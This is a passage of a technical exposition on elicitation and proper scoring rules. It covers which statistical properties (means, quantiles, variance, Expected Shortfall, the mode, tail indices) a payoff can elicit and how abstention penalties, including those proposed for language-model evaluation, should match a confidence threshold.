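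| Property | V(r, y) | Correct report for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r − y | 55 |
| 90% quantile | 0.1 if y ≤ r, −0.9 if y > r | 91 |
| 90% expectile | 0.1(r − y) if y ≤ r, 0.9(r − y) if y > r | 77.5 |
| Expected y² / expected y | y(r − y) | 67.3 |

An identification function can be used to check a forecaster's record, because the average of V over many honest and accurate forecasts should be close to zero. For a 90% quantile, the outcome should exceed the forecast about one time in ten. But this check is a poor basis for payment, because a forecaster could pass it by naming an absurdly high number nine times out of ten and an absurdly low one the tenth time.

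To pay for the property, the questioner needs a score, and the identification function determines what that score can look like. Write S'(r, y) for the slope of the score, meaning how fast the payment changes as the report rises. Take a forecaster who is sure that the outcome will be either a or b, and choose the probability p of a so that r is the correct report. At that report the expected payoff is at its peak, so its slope is zero. The expected value of V is also zero:

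p S'(r, a) + (1 − p) S'(r, b) = 0

p V(r, a) + (1 − p) V(r, b) = 0.

Together, these equations imply that S'(r, a)/V(r, a) = S'(r, b)/V(r, b). Comparing other pairs of outcomes in the same way shows that the ratio of S' to V depends only on the report. An expected payoff that peaks at the truth has to fall when the report is too high, so

S'(r, y) = −w(r) V(r, y)

for some weight w(r) that is never negative. Gneiting calls this Osband's principle, after the unpublished dissertation in which the method originated.

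With V = r − y, a constant weight of 2 gives squared error and a weight of 1/r² gives QLIKE. The weight for a mean is the second derivative of G, as it was for a probability. We can also describe these payoffs as a set of bets, as before. For the 90% quantile, each level c has a ticket that gains 90 cents if demand exceeds c and loses 10 cents if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports r buys all the tickets for levels below r, and w(c) describes how many tickets there are near each level c. An honest forecaster buys exactly the tickets with a positive expected value.

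This also means that every score that elicits the mean ranks two wrong forecasts the same way if they are on the same side of the truth. The expected payoff rises up to the correct report and falls after it, so if the true mean is 10, a forecast of 7 always beats a forecast of 5. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call this feature order-sensitivity. They note that any score that elicits a single-number property has it, as long as the property changes continuously when one belief is gradually mixed with another. If the two forecasts are on opposite sides of the truth, the ranking can depend on the weight. With the same true mean, a forecast of 5 beats a forecast of 16 under squared error, because their expected losses exceed that of the correct report by 25 and 36. Under QLIKE the differences are 0.31 and 0.10, so 16 beats 5.

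### Which continuous properties are elicitable

Steinwart and colleagues give a general test for properties that take a continuous range of values. Their theorem concerns beliefs with bounded densities, and the property must meet two conditions. A small change in the belief may change the property only slightly. And unless the property is already at the end of its range, arbitrarily small changes to the belief must be able to push it up or down. For such properties, three statements are equivalent:

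- The property is elicitable.
- It has a bounded identification function.
- Its level sets are convex.

A level set contains all the beliefs that share one value of the property, such as all distributions with a mean of 55. It is convex if mixing any two of its members always gives another member. Every level set of an elicitable property must be convex. If a forecaster thinks two beliefs are equally likely to be right, the expected payoff of any report is the average of its expected payoffs under the two beliefs. So if 55 is the best report under each belief, it is also the best report under the mixture.

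The other direction is harder to prove. If the level sets are convex and the property is continuous, then for any value t, the beliefs for which the property is below t form a convex set, as do those for which it is above t, and a flat boundary can separate the two sets. The beliefs on this boundary are those under which some function of the outcome has an expected value of zero, and that function serves as V(t, y). Repeating this step for every t gives an identification function, and adding up the corresponding bets gives a score. The theorem also shows that every order-sensitive score whose payments don't change too abruptly with the report is a weighted sum of these bets, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. The proof doesn't give a method for finding V, but for familiar properties a short calculation is enough.

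The strategy comes from Lambert, who had announced a similar theorem, but Steinwart and colleagues found an error in a 2012 draft that Lambert later replaced. The bets can be added up only if the boundaries for different values of t fit together well enough, and the draft's argument for this fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Steinwart and colleagues used a different argument for this step and also extended the result to all bounded densities.

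*Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) shows that convex level sets are not enough in general to make a property elicitable. For example, the most likely value of a continuous quantity has convex level sets but isn't elicitable.

### Choosing an answer from a list

A questioner may only need the forecaster to pick one of several answers, such as a win, a draw or a loss. The simplest payoff is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The expected payment in dollars equals the probability that the guess is correct, so the forecaster picks the answer they think is most likely.

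Such a payment gives no credit for near misses. Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow's rain will be light with probability 40%, moderate with 25% and heavy with 35%. The best guess is "light" and the next best is "heavy", even though "moderate" is closer to "light". Fissler and Ziegel point out that order-sensitivity, which follows almost automatically for continuous properties, can fail in this way when the list of answers is finite.

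When the answers come from a finite list, the definition of elicitable has to allow ties. At the border between beliefs that favour one answer and beliefs that favour another, both answers have the same expected payoff. Frongillo and Kash show that both must count as correct there, so a number rounded down, for example, isn't elicitable. A questioner could pay for a mean rounded to the nearest whole number, but only by accepting either one when the mean is exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

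### Paying for "I don't know"

When a wrong answer does harm, the questioner may want the forecaster to answer only if sufficiently confident. Let the required confidence be t, and pay 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A forecaster whose best answer has probability q of being right expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

from giving it. This is positive only if q is above t, so the forecaster answers above confidence t and abstains below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

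Without a penalty, t is zero and guessing always raises the expected score. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have therefore deducted points for wrong answers. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point gives a blind guess an average score of zero, although a student who can rule out one option still gains by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the questions put to language models. If the threshold is not stated, a model has to trade off wrong answers against abstentions without information about their relative scores, and no single model will be best for every threshold unless it is always right.

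The penalty has to match the threshold. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the earlier paper printed a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, where the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the best policy is to answer whenever confidence exceeds 67%. The 2026 paper also uses an equivalent version without negative numbers, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected payoff is then q for answering and 0.75 for abstaining.

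Paying for abstentions gets expensive when a hired worker has many questions to answer. With five questions, $2 for each right answer and a threshold of 80%, a worker who skips everything collects $8 out of a possible $10. Frongillo and Kash analyse a cheaper scheme for crowdsourcing. It starts from a small base payment, multiplies it by 1/t for every right answer, where t is the threshold, leaves it unchanged for every skipped question and cuts it to zero after any wrong answer. At confidence t, answering and skipping have the same expected payment, so the worker answers only above t. With the same $10 maximum, skipping all five questions earns $3.28. Frongillo and Kash prove that this is the only truthful scheme with a given maximum payment that pays nothing when every attempted answer is wrong. But the worker loses the whole payment after a single mistake, so the scheme depends heavily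 on the assumption that they don't mind risk.

### The geometry of multiple-choice questions

"Is your confidence above t?" is a multiple-choice question about the forecaster's belief, and Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out which questions of this kind a payment can get forecasters to answer truthfully. For a yes/no event, the expected payoff of each answer, plotted against the event's probability, is a straight line. The forecaster picks the answer whose line is highest at the probability they believe, so each answer is best on a single interval of probabilities.

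This rules out some natural questions, such as "Is your probability of rain between 40% and 60%?" The answer "no" would have to have the higher expected payoff at both ends of the scale but not in the middle. That is impossible because each answer's expected payoff is a straight line in the probability of rain, and two straight lines cross at most once. Splitting "no" into "below 40%" and "above 60%" solves the problem. The questioner can pay nothing for "below 40%", 0.6 if it rains and −0.4 if it doesn't for "between 40% and 60%", and 1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't for "above 60%". These are the payoffs from buying no tickets, a 40-cent ticket, or both a 40-cent and a 60-cent ticket.

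With three outcomes, such as a win, a draw and a loss, the possible beliefs form a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each answer's expected payoff, plotted over this triangle, is now a plane. Two planes meet in a straight line, so straight borders divide the triangle into convex regions, one for each answer. If the forecaster may abstain and the threshold is 50%, the borders cut off the three corners and leave a smaller triangle in the middle for abstaining.

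Truthful payoffs exist only if every answer's region is convex, but convexity is not enough. In one example, a triangular region for answer D is surrounded by convex regions for A, B and C. Three borders run outwards from the corners of D, separating A from B, B from C, and C from A. If the payoffs are truthful, the two answers on either side of a border have equal expected payoffs along the whole line that contains it. Where the first two lines cross, A, B and C therefore all have the same expected payoff, so the third line must pass through that point too. If the borders slant like the blades of a pinwheel, the three lines don't meet at one point, and no payoffs can make the question truthful.

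The divisions that do work are what geometers call power diagrams. To draw one, place a point for each answer, assign it a number, and give every belief to the answer with the smallest squared distance minus that number. If the numbers are all equal, each belief simply goes to the nearest point. To see the connection with payments, list the payoffs of answer i for the three outcomes as a point sᵢ, and write the belief as a point p. The expected payoff is the sum of the products of their coordinates, sᵢ · p, and

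|p − sᵢ|² − |sᵢ|² = |p|² − 2 sᵢ · p.

Because |p|² is the same for every answer, the answer with the highest expected payoff is the one with the smallest value of |p − sᵢ|² − |sᵢ|². If the payoff is a dollar for a correct guess, the points sᵢ are the corners of the triangle and the values |sᵢ|² are all equal, so the forecaster names the outcome whose corner is nearest to their belief.

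## Quantities that no payoff can elicit alone

A questioner may want to know how spread out a forecaster's belief is, or how large the loss would be in the worst cases. No payoff can elicit either quantity as a single number. The proof uses only the fact that expected payoffs are averages.

Under a mixture of two beliefs, a report's expected payoff is a weighted average of its expected payoffs under each. A report that is uniquely best under both beliefs is therefore also uniquely best under the mixture, so the level sets of an elicitable property must be convex. If two beliefs give a property the same value but some mixture of them gives it a different value, no payoff can elicit that property. Gneiting credits this test to Osband.

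### Variance and Expected Shortfall

The variance is not elicitable. A forecaster who is certain that the outcome will be 0 has a belief with zero variance, and so does one who is certain that it will be 1. Any payoff that makes zero the best report for both of them also makes it the best report for someone who thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely, but that person's belief has a variance of 0.25. More generally, the variance of an even mixture of two beliefs is the average of their variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between their means, so any two beliefs with the same variance and different means provide a counterexample.

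The same problem affects checks on a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster knows every outcome in advance and honestly reports a variance of zero each day. If half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, an examiner who pools days with the same forecast will find a variance of 0.25. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) cites a proof that a perfect forecaster is sure to pass this kind of check only if the property has convex level sets.

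Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst cases, which make up a chosen fraction of all cases. The table shows two beliefs with the same ES over the worst half of cases, and their even mixture.

| Belief | Chance of losing 0 | Chance of losing 1 | Chance of losing 2 | ES over the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.25 |

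For the gamble, the worst half of cases consists of a 1/4 chance of losing 2 and a 1/4 chance of losing nothing. In the mixture, losses of 1 replace those zeros, so the worst half consists of a 1/8 chance of losing 2 and a 3/8 chance of losing 1, for an average loss of 1.25.

Gneiting gives a construction that works for any fraction. In an example for the worst 5%, one portfolio loses nothing with probability 95%, $1 million with probability 2.5% and $5 million with probability 2.5%. Another loses $2 million with probability 95% and $3 million with probability 5%. Both have an ES of $3 million, but their even mixture has an ES of $3.25 million. Gneiting suggests that the lack of a payoff that elicits ES alone may partly explain why he found so much less research on evaluating ES forecasts than on Value at Risk. A questioner can still obtain the variance or ES by asking for a second number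 in the same report.

The sum of two elicitable properties can fail the test. For example, the sum of the 10% and 90% quantiles is 10 for someone who is certain of 5, and also for someone who assigns probability 15% to 0 and 85% to 10. For an even mixture of these two forecasts, the 10% quantile is 5 and the 90% quantile is 10, so the sum is 15. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) studies variants of the quantile in which the required probability depends on the size of the loss. Variants whose required probability falls as the loss grows always pass the test, but some others fail it.

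### The mode

A property can pass the test of having convex level sets and still not be elicitable. The mode of a continuous quantity is the value at which its density is highest. If two densities both peak at 3, any mixture of them does too, so the mode has convex level sets. Gneiting wrote in 2010 that he did not know whether the mode was elicitable. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that it isn't, the first such result for a property with convex level sets.

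Heinrich's proof used densities with a tall, extremely thin spike. The spike determines the mode but may contain so little probability that it hardly affects any expected payoff. However many outcomes an observer has seen, a higher spike could still exist where none of them fell. Few real quantities behave like this, so the proof's practical importance was debatable. But Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, showed that the mode remains non-elicitable even if the questioner allows only continuous densities with a single peak. This matters because people publish modes. The Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Report, for example, gave the mean, median and mode of its forecasts.

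Their proof uses almost flat densities. Take a flat density over an interval that includes 3 and 5. If we raise it slightly at 3, a report of 3 must have a higher expected payoff than a report of 5. If we raise it at 5 instead, the order must reverse. Both densities can be as close to the flat one as we like, so under the flat density the two reports must have the same expected payoff.

This is true for every interval that includes 3 and 5. The two reports therefore earn the same in total over outcomes from 3 to 5 and from 3 to 6, so they must also earn the same in total over outcomes from 5 to 6. Varying the endpoint shows that they earn the same at almost every outcome above 5, and a similar argument covers outcomes below 3. Two reports can thus earn different amounts only if the outcome falls between them, so the payment can depend only on whether the report was too high or too low. But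 a flat density over any shorter interval between 3 and 5 shows that these two payments must also be equal. The payment therefore doesn't depend on the report, so it can't elicit anything.

Steinwart and colleagues' theorem that convex level sets are sufficient for a continuous property to be elicitable doesn't apply to the mode, because the mode isn't continuous. If a belief has two peaks of almost equal height, a tiny change in the belief can move the mode from one to the other. When the list of outcomes is finite, paying a dollar for a correct guess elicits the mode.

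Dearborn and Frongillo (2020), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that a questioner cannot calculate the mode from any fixed number of other quantities if those quantities have identification functions, as means and quantiles do. Suppose the forecaster reports k such quantities, and take a density with at least k + 2 separate bumps of nearly equal height. Each reported number puts one linear constraint on the heights. There are more bumps than constraints, so some change to the heights leaves all k numbers correct. If we make that change large enough, a different bump becomes the tallest. The two densities then have the same k numbers but different modes. Dearborn and Frongillo extended the proof to mixtures of bell curves.

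The usual substitute is to pay a dollar if the outcome is within some distance ε of the report, like the bonus in Frongillo's weather story. The best report is the midpoint of the interval of length 2ε that contains the most probability. For continuous densities, this midpoint approaches the mode as ε shrinks, so in principle the questioner can get as close to the mode as they like.

It may take a very large number of outcomes to tell a good report from a bad one. Dearborn and Frongillo drew 1,000 samples of 10,000 outcomes each from a density with a narrow peak near −2, the true mode, and a slightly lower, much broader peak at 2. For each sample, they found the report that would have earned the most. With ε = 0.5, that report was always nearer to the lower peak, because an interval that wide contains more probability there (19.6% against 17.7%). With ε = 0.1, it was nearer to the true mode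 in only 447 samples, and smaller values of ε did no better. At ε = 0.1, the interval around the true mode does contain more outcomes on average, about 408 of the 10,000 against 399 for the interval around the lower peak, but each count typically varies by about 20 by chance.

### The far tail

Suppose the questioner asks for the largest possible loss. A forecaster who is sure that the loss can't exceed $10 million should report 10. If the same forecaster gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a loss of $100 million, the correct report jumps to 100. But the expected payoff from each report changes linearly with that probability. If reporting 10 has a higher expected payoff than reporting 100 when the probability is zero, it still does when the probability is small enough, even though the correct report is then 100.

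Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, use this kind of argument to rule out a class of properties they call max-functionals. A max-functional's value for any mixture of two beliefs is the larger of its values for those beliefs. If those values are equal, the mixture has the same value, so every max-functional passes the convexity test, but none is elicitable unless it has the same value for every belief. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) gives a version of the argument for properties that can have several correct values.

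The class includes the extreme value index of a heavy-tailed quantity, which describes how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls. Far enough out, the chance of exceeding x is roughly proportional to x^(−1/γ), where γ is the index, so doubling x divides the chance by four if γ is 0.5 and by two if γ is 1. If a forecaster whose belief has an index of 0.5 gives a tiny weight to a belief with an index of 1, the mixture has an index of 1, because nearly all of the far-tail probability comes from the second belief. The class also includes a common measure of how often two quantities are extreme together.

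A payoff can elicit the variance or ES if the report includes one extra number. But Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no fixed number of well-behaved quantities is enough to elicit an unbounded max-functional such as the extreme value index.

Asking for the whole distribution doesn't help either. Their theorem that a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the truth has a short proof. Let G be the true distribution, let F have a heavier tail, and let M be a mixture with weight λ on F and 1 − λ on G. Write C for the expected cost of reporting M when G is true, and D for the expected cost of reporting G when F is true. If M were true, reporting M would do at least as well as reporting G under any proper score. That comparison is an average of two cases. With weight 1 − λ the truth is G, and M does worse than G by C. With weight λ the truth is F, and M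 does better than G by at most D, because no report does better than F. Therefore (1 − λ)C ≤ λD, or

C ≤ λD / (1 − λ).

If λ is one in a million and D is finite, reporting M lowers the expected payoff by at most about a millionth of D, even though M has the same extreme value index as F.

Using several scores at once doesn't solve this problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* proves that the expected differences in score can be tiny under all of them at the same time. It also argues that a test showing only whether the tail was exactly right would be of little use, because scores are meant to rank imperfect forecasts. It proposes checking instead whether outcomes beyond high thresholds agree with the forecasts for that region.

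Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, rank forecasts of the index by changing what they score. They keep only the largest outcomes from a long series and divide each by a threshold, the largest outcome they left out. They raise the threshold as the series grows. For heavy-tailed quantities, the distribution of these ratios then approaches one that depends only on the index, so a proper score can separate different values of the index. A fixed threshold wouldn't guarantee this, because the outcomes just above it may not behave like the far tail.

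Bladt and Øhlenschlæger report promising results in simulations, even with fairly small samples, but the method assumes that the observed extremes resemble the unobserved ones. If one in a million insurance claims comes from a distribution with a much heavier tail, a sample of 10,000 claims will almost certainly include none of them, and the ranking will favour a forecast with the lighter tail.

### Asking about catastrophes

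Someone who wants an honest estimate of catastrophic risk should therefore avoid paying for a worst case or a tail index. The probability that a loss will exceed a stated threshold is elicitable, because it is the probability of a yes/no event. An example is the chance that a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people. High quantiles are elicitable too. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that analysts often want the extreme value index only as a step towards a high quantile or ES, both of which are easier to elicit.

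The answers don't determine what the forecaster believes beyond the highest threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of more than 10 million deaths and a 0.25% chance of more than 20 million. If every further doubling also divides the probability by four, the chance of more than 1.28 billion deaths is about 1 in 1.6 million. If every further doubling only halves it, the chance is about 1 in 26,000. A questioner who wants to know the chance of more than 1.28 billion deaths has to ask about that threshold directly, preferably with a score that is sensitive to small probabilities, such as the logarithmic score.

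### Ruling out some beliefs

A payoff that elicits a property still does so when the questioner rules out some beliefs. Ruling out beliefs can also make a property elicitable by removing the pairs of beliefs that prevented it from being so. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that this works for both the variance and ES.

The counterexamples for the variance need beliefs with different means. If the questioner already knows that the mean is m, the variance is just the expected value of (y − m)², and squared error elicits it:

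S(r, y) = −(r − (y − m)²)².

The counterexamples for ES similarly use beliefs with different Values at Risk. If the questioner knows that the loss exceeded 5% of the time is v, the ES over the worst 5% is the expected value of

v + max(y − v, 0) / 0.05,

so squared error works again. Likewise, if the questioner is sure that the forecaster's density is symmetric with a single peak, the mode equals the mean and the median, and any payoff for one of those will elicit it.

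Restricting beliefs to a familiar family may not be enough. Suppose the questioner allows only bell curves, with any mean and any variance. If a payoff elicited the variance, the best report for every bell curve with a variance of 1 would be 1, whatever the mean. Mixing these curves so that their means follow a bell curve with a variance of 3 produces a bell curve with a variance of 4. By the mixture argument, the best report for this new curve would still be 1, so the variance is not elicitable even among bell curves.

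A restriction on the forecaster's beliefs can also be wrong. If y is at least 1 and the chance of exceeding x is exactly x^(−1/γ) for every x above 1, the expected value of ln y is γ, so the payoff −(r − ln y)² elicits the extreme value index. But suppose the forecaster believes y follows a mixture of two such distributions, one with index 0.5 and the other with index 1 and a weight of one in a million. The best report is then 0.5000005, while the true index is 1. The payoff elicits the expected value of ln y, which equals the index only if the questioner's assumption holds.

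### When the data reveal only part of the answer

All of these limits apply to short reports about an outcome that the questioner will see. Azrieli and colleagues allow reports of any length, but in their setting the payer sees only data related to the unknown quantity. They conclude that a payment with a strict penalty for lying can reveal exactly those parts of an analyst's private belief that follow from the analyst's probabilities for the data. If two beliefs imply the same probabilities for the data, every report has the same expected payment under both, so no payment can separate them.

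In their drug example, one company is sure that a drug works for half the population, while another thinks it equally likely that the drug works for everyone or for no one. Both expect a trial on one random person to succeed with probability 50%, so no payment based on that trial can distinguish their beliefs. With two trials, the first company gives a 25% chance to two successes and the second gives 50%, so the regulator can pay them to reveal the difference.

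The most likely value is again hard to elicit. If the unknown quantity has finitely many possible values, data that let the payer elicit the most likely one also let the payer elicit the entire belief. Otherwise, some change to the analyst's belief would leave the probabilities of the data unchanged. If the analyst initially considered all values equally likely, a small change of this kind would make one value the most likely, and a small change in the opposite direction would make another the most likely. Any payment based on the data would have the same expected value under both resulting beliefs, so the payer could not elicit the most likely value.

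Assumptions about how data are generated can make up for having very little data. Suppose an army has N tanks, numbered from 1 to N, and the payer will see the number k of one tank captured at random. For any positive integer m, the payer can define w as 1 if k is at most m, −m if k is m + 1, and 0 if k is larger. If N is at most m, w is always 1. If N is larger than m, the average of w is m/N − m/N = 0. The analyst's expected value of w is therefore their probability that there are at most m tanks, and the payoff −(r − w)² for a report r elicits it. The payer can elicit the analyst's whole belief about N from a single tank by adding up these payoffs for every m, with small enough weights for large m.

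Some kinds of noise in the data prevent elicitation, but others don't. If a coin flip replaces the result of the drug trial one time in ten, the regulator can still elicit the company's mean estimate with equally strong incentives, although this may require a wider range of payments. If the recorded result is reversed half the time, the company expects a 50% success rate whatever it believes about the drug, so payments based on that result can't elicit its beliefs.

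## Eliciting several quantities in one report

No payoff elicits the variance alone, but a payoff can elicit the mean and variance together. The counterexamples for the variance mix beliefs that have the same variance but different means. When forecasters also report the mean, those beliefs have different best reports, so their mixture need not share a best report with either one.

### Adding and translating payoffs

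If several properties are elicitable separately, the questioner can elicit them together by paying the sum of their scores. Each term depends on only one of the reported numbers, so the forecaster maximises the sum by maximising every term. For the mean m of an outcome y and the mean s of its square, the questioner can pay

−(m − y)² − (s − y²)².

The variance is s − m², so the questioner could stop here and do the subtraction. But the forecaster can also report the mean and the variance v directly. The questioner then works out s = v + m² and pays

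−(m − y)² − (v + m² − y²)².

Every pair (m, v) corresponds to exactly one pair (m, s), so the best report of one kind translates into the best report of the other. More generally, if two lists of properties determine each other, either both are elicitable or neither is. This is the revelation principle, which *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) traces to Osband's dissertation.

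The payoff's expected value depends on the mean of y⁴, which can be infinite even when the variance is finite. Fissler and Ziegel avoid this by replacing the square in the tangent construction with the curve x²/(1 + |x|), which grows only in proportion to x when x is large. The payoff also adds a term in squared dollars to a term in dollars to the fourth power. Switching to cents multiplies the first term by 10,000 and the second by 100 million, which can change the ranking of two imperfect forecasters.

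### An action and its expected cost

Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, give a construction that covers the variance, Expected Shortfall and many other quantities. Suppose someone has to choose an action a, which will cost L(a, y) if the outcome is y. The construction elicits the lowest expected cost that any action can achieve,

minimum over a of E[L(a, Y)],

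where E stands for the expected value under the forecaster's belief and Y for the outcome before anyone knows it. The forecaster reports an action a and its expected cost r, and receives

S((a, r), y) = f(r) + f'(r)(L(a, y) − r),

where f is a strictly convex, decreasing curve.

The proof that both parts of the best report are truthful takes two steps. The first step holds the action fixed. The cost L(a, y) is then a number that the forecaster will see later, and the score is the tangent payoff for its mean, so the forecaster does best to report the expected cost honestly, whatever the action. The second step compares actions. When r is honest, the expected payoff is f evaluated at the action's expected cost. Because f is decreasing, the forecaster does best to choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

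The shop from earlier, which loses 10 cents on each unsold umbrella and 90 cents on each one it runs short, can serve as an example. Its best stock was 91 umbrellas, with an expected cost of $4.05. With f(r) = −ln r, the score becomes

1 − ln r − L(a, y)/r.

An honest report of 91 umbrellas and $4.05 earns −1.40 on average. Keeping the 91 umbrellas but understating the cost as $2 earns −1.72. Stocking 55 umbrellas and honestly stating their expected cost of $11.25 earns −2.42.

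The condition that f decreases is easy to overlook. Suppose the questioner wants to know the most likely result of a football match and the probability of that result, a pair to which Frongillo and Kash apply their theorem. The cost is 0 for a correct pick and 1 for a wrong one, so r is the chance of being wrong, and c = 1 − r is the forecaster's confidence. With f(r) = (1 − r)², which decreases as r goes from 0 to 1, the score is 2c − c² for a correct pick and −c² for a wrong one. The questioner therefore awards one point for a correct pick and, whether the pick is correct or wrong, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence.

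A forecaster who gives a win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20% expects to score 0.25 by picking the win with 50% confidence, and 0.09 by picking the draw with 30%. If the questioner drops the point for a correct pick and scores only the confidence, the forecaster expects −0.25 from the win and −0.16 from the loss. The forecaster therefore picks the loss, the least likely result, because it is the easiest to be accurate about.

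### Mean and variance again

For the variance, let the cost be (m − y)². The best m is the mean, and the expected cost that remains is the variance. With f(v) = −ln v, the questioner pays

1 − ln v − (m − y)²/v.

Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the logarithmic score of a bell curve with mean m and variance v. A questioner can therefore ask forecasters to summarise their beliefs as bell curves and pay them by the logarithmic score. Even forecasters whose beliefs look nothing like bell curves maximise their expected payment by reporting the mean and variance of those beliefs.

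The variance must be positive, though, because someone certain of the outcome could raise this score without limit by reporting ever smaller variances. The curve f(v) = e^(−v) removes that problem and gives the payoff e^(−v) × (1 + v − (m − y)²). Frongillo and Kash note that the construction does not produce every payoff for the pair. The payoff built from the two moments, for example, does not have this form.

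### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

For Value at Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES), the cost is

L(a, y) = a + max(y − a, 0) / (1 − level).

At the 95% level the divisor is 0.05. A hypothetical bank sets aside an amount a to cover its losses. Every dollar set aside costs it $1, and every dollar of loss beyond a costs it $20. Setting aside one more dollar saves $20 if the loss exceeds a, so it is worthwhile as long as the probability of such a loss is above 5%. The best amount is therefore the 95% VaR. The expected cost at that point is the VaR plus the average excess over the VaR in the worst 5% of cases, which equals the ES.

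Suppose the bank believes that it will lose 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02. The chance of losing more than a is 10% for any a from 0 up to 10, and 2% from there up to 100, so the VaR is 10. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% in which the bank loses 100 and another 3% in which it loses 10, so the ES is

(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46.

The cost function gives the same figure, 10 + 0.02 × 90 / 0.05 = 46. The table shows the bank's expected score for several reports when the score is 1 − ln r − L(a, y)/r.

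| Reported VaR (a) | Reported ES (r) | Expected cost of a | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 46 | −3.83 |
| 10 | 23 | 46 | −4.14 |
| 10 | 92 | 46 | −4.02 |
| 0 | 56 | 56 | −4.03 |
| 20 | 52 | 52 | −3.95 |

The first row is the honest report. In the last two rows the bank gives the wrong VaR but states the expected cost of that choice correctly. Halving the ES lowers the bank's score more than doubling it does. If the bank switches from dollars to cents, every score falls by ln 100, so the differences between scores stay the same.

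### The Fissler–Ziegel theorem

Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair whenever the loss has a finite mean and its VaR is unique. Frongillo and Kash say they found their more general construction by studying this result. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* presents a similar construction, developed independently, and Peter Grünwald had earlier used a version of it in work on data compression.

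With the signs converted, the general score for the 95% level is

S = −(1[y ≤ a] − 0.95)(g(a) − g(y)) + f(r) + f'(r)(L(a, y) − r).

The first term is the quantile payoff from earlier, where g can be any function that never decreases. The questioner can drop this term by making g constant. The rest is the construction above, with f strictly convex and strictly decreasing. Fissler and Ziegel also show that, under some conditions on smoothness and the range of possible beliefs, every score for the pair has this form, apart from an added amount that depends only on the outcome. They leave open which f and g a questioner should choose in practice.

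The theorem extends to weighted averages of ES at several levels, which a questioner can elicit by also asking for the VaR at each level. In the construction, the action becomes the list of VaRs, and the cost becomes the weighted average of their separate costs.

The result settled a question about the scope of the revelation principle. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured in 2015 that a list containing a non-elicitable property could be elicitable only if it translated one-to-one into a list of separately elicitable properties, as the mean and variance do. VaR and ES are a counterexample both to this conjecture and to a proposition in Osband's dissertation that any score for a list including a quantile must be the sum of a score for the quantile and a score for everything else. In the score for VaR and ES, the factor f'(r) multiplies L(a, y), so the score can't be split into a separate term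 for each report.

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed a score for the pair in 2014. It works only if the ES is less than W times the VaR, where W is a constant the questioner fixes beforehand. In the example above, W would have to be greater than 4.6. Fissler and Ziegel point out that Acerbi and Székely showed only that the truth scores better than nearby reports, not all other reports.

Fissler and Ziegel's own theorem needed a correction as well. It also covered questioners who accept only some pairs of numbers, and it required a certain combination of f and g to increase over the accepted pairs. The proof applied this requirement to pairs that combined the VaR of one report with the ES of another, which the questioner might not accept. *Supplement to "Erratum"* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the questioner accepts only pairs whose VaR is zero or less and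 whose ES is no larger than the VaR in absolute value. A forecaster who is sure of breaking even scores 2 for honestly reporting zero for both, but 11.61 for reporting a VaR of −2 and an ES of 1.8. An extra condition on the accepted pairs repairs the theorem. This condition holds if the questioner accepts every pair in which the ES is at least as large as the VaR, so the main result still holds.

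### Judging one number at a time

When a score is a sum with one term for each reported number, the questioner can judge each number separately. For example, a shop that asks two forecasters for the 10% and 90% quantiles of demand can find that one forecaster is better at the 10% quantile and the other at the 90% quantile.

Fissler and Ziegel prove that, if the range of possible beliefs is wide enough, every score for a list of different quantiles is a sum of scores for the individual quantiles. The same is true of expectiles other than the 50% expectile, which is the mean. This answered a question that Gneiting and Raftery had raised. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* adds that the proof works only within rectangular blocks of possible reports. This is a limitation because not every pair of numbers is a possible report, since the 10% quantile, for example, can never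 exceed the 90% quantile.

Means allow more freedom. If a forecaster reports the means m₁ and m₂ of two quantities, the questioner can pay

−(m₁ − y₁)² − (m₂ − y₂)² − (m₁ − y₁)(m₂ − y₂).

An honest report is still best, but the score now penalises two errors in the same direction more than two errors in opposite directions, which might suit someone who cares about the total. For two quantiles, no payoff can penalise errors this way and still make the honest report best.

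ES is at the other extreme, because a questioner can't judge it without its VaR. The bank's true VaR and ES are 10 and 46. A forecaster who reports 0 and 46 has the ES exactly right but expects a score of −4.05. Because the score depends on both numbers, another forecaster who reports 10 and 70 expects a higher score, −3.91, despite overstating the ES by about half.

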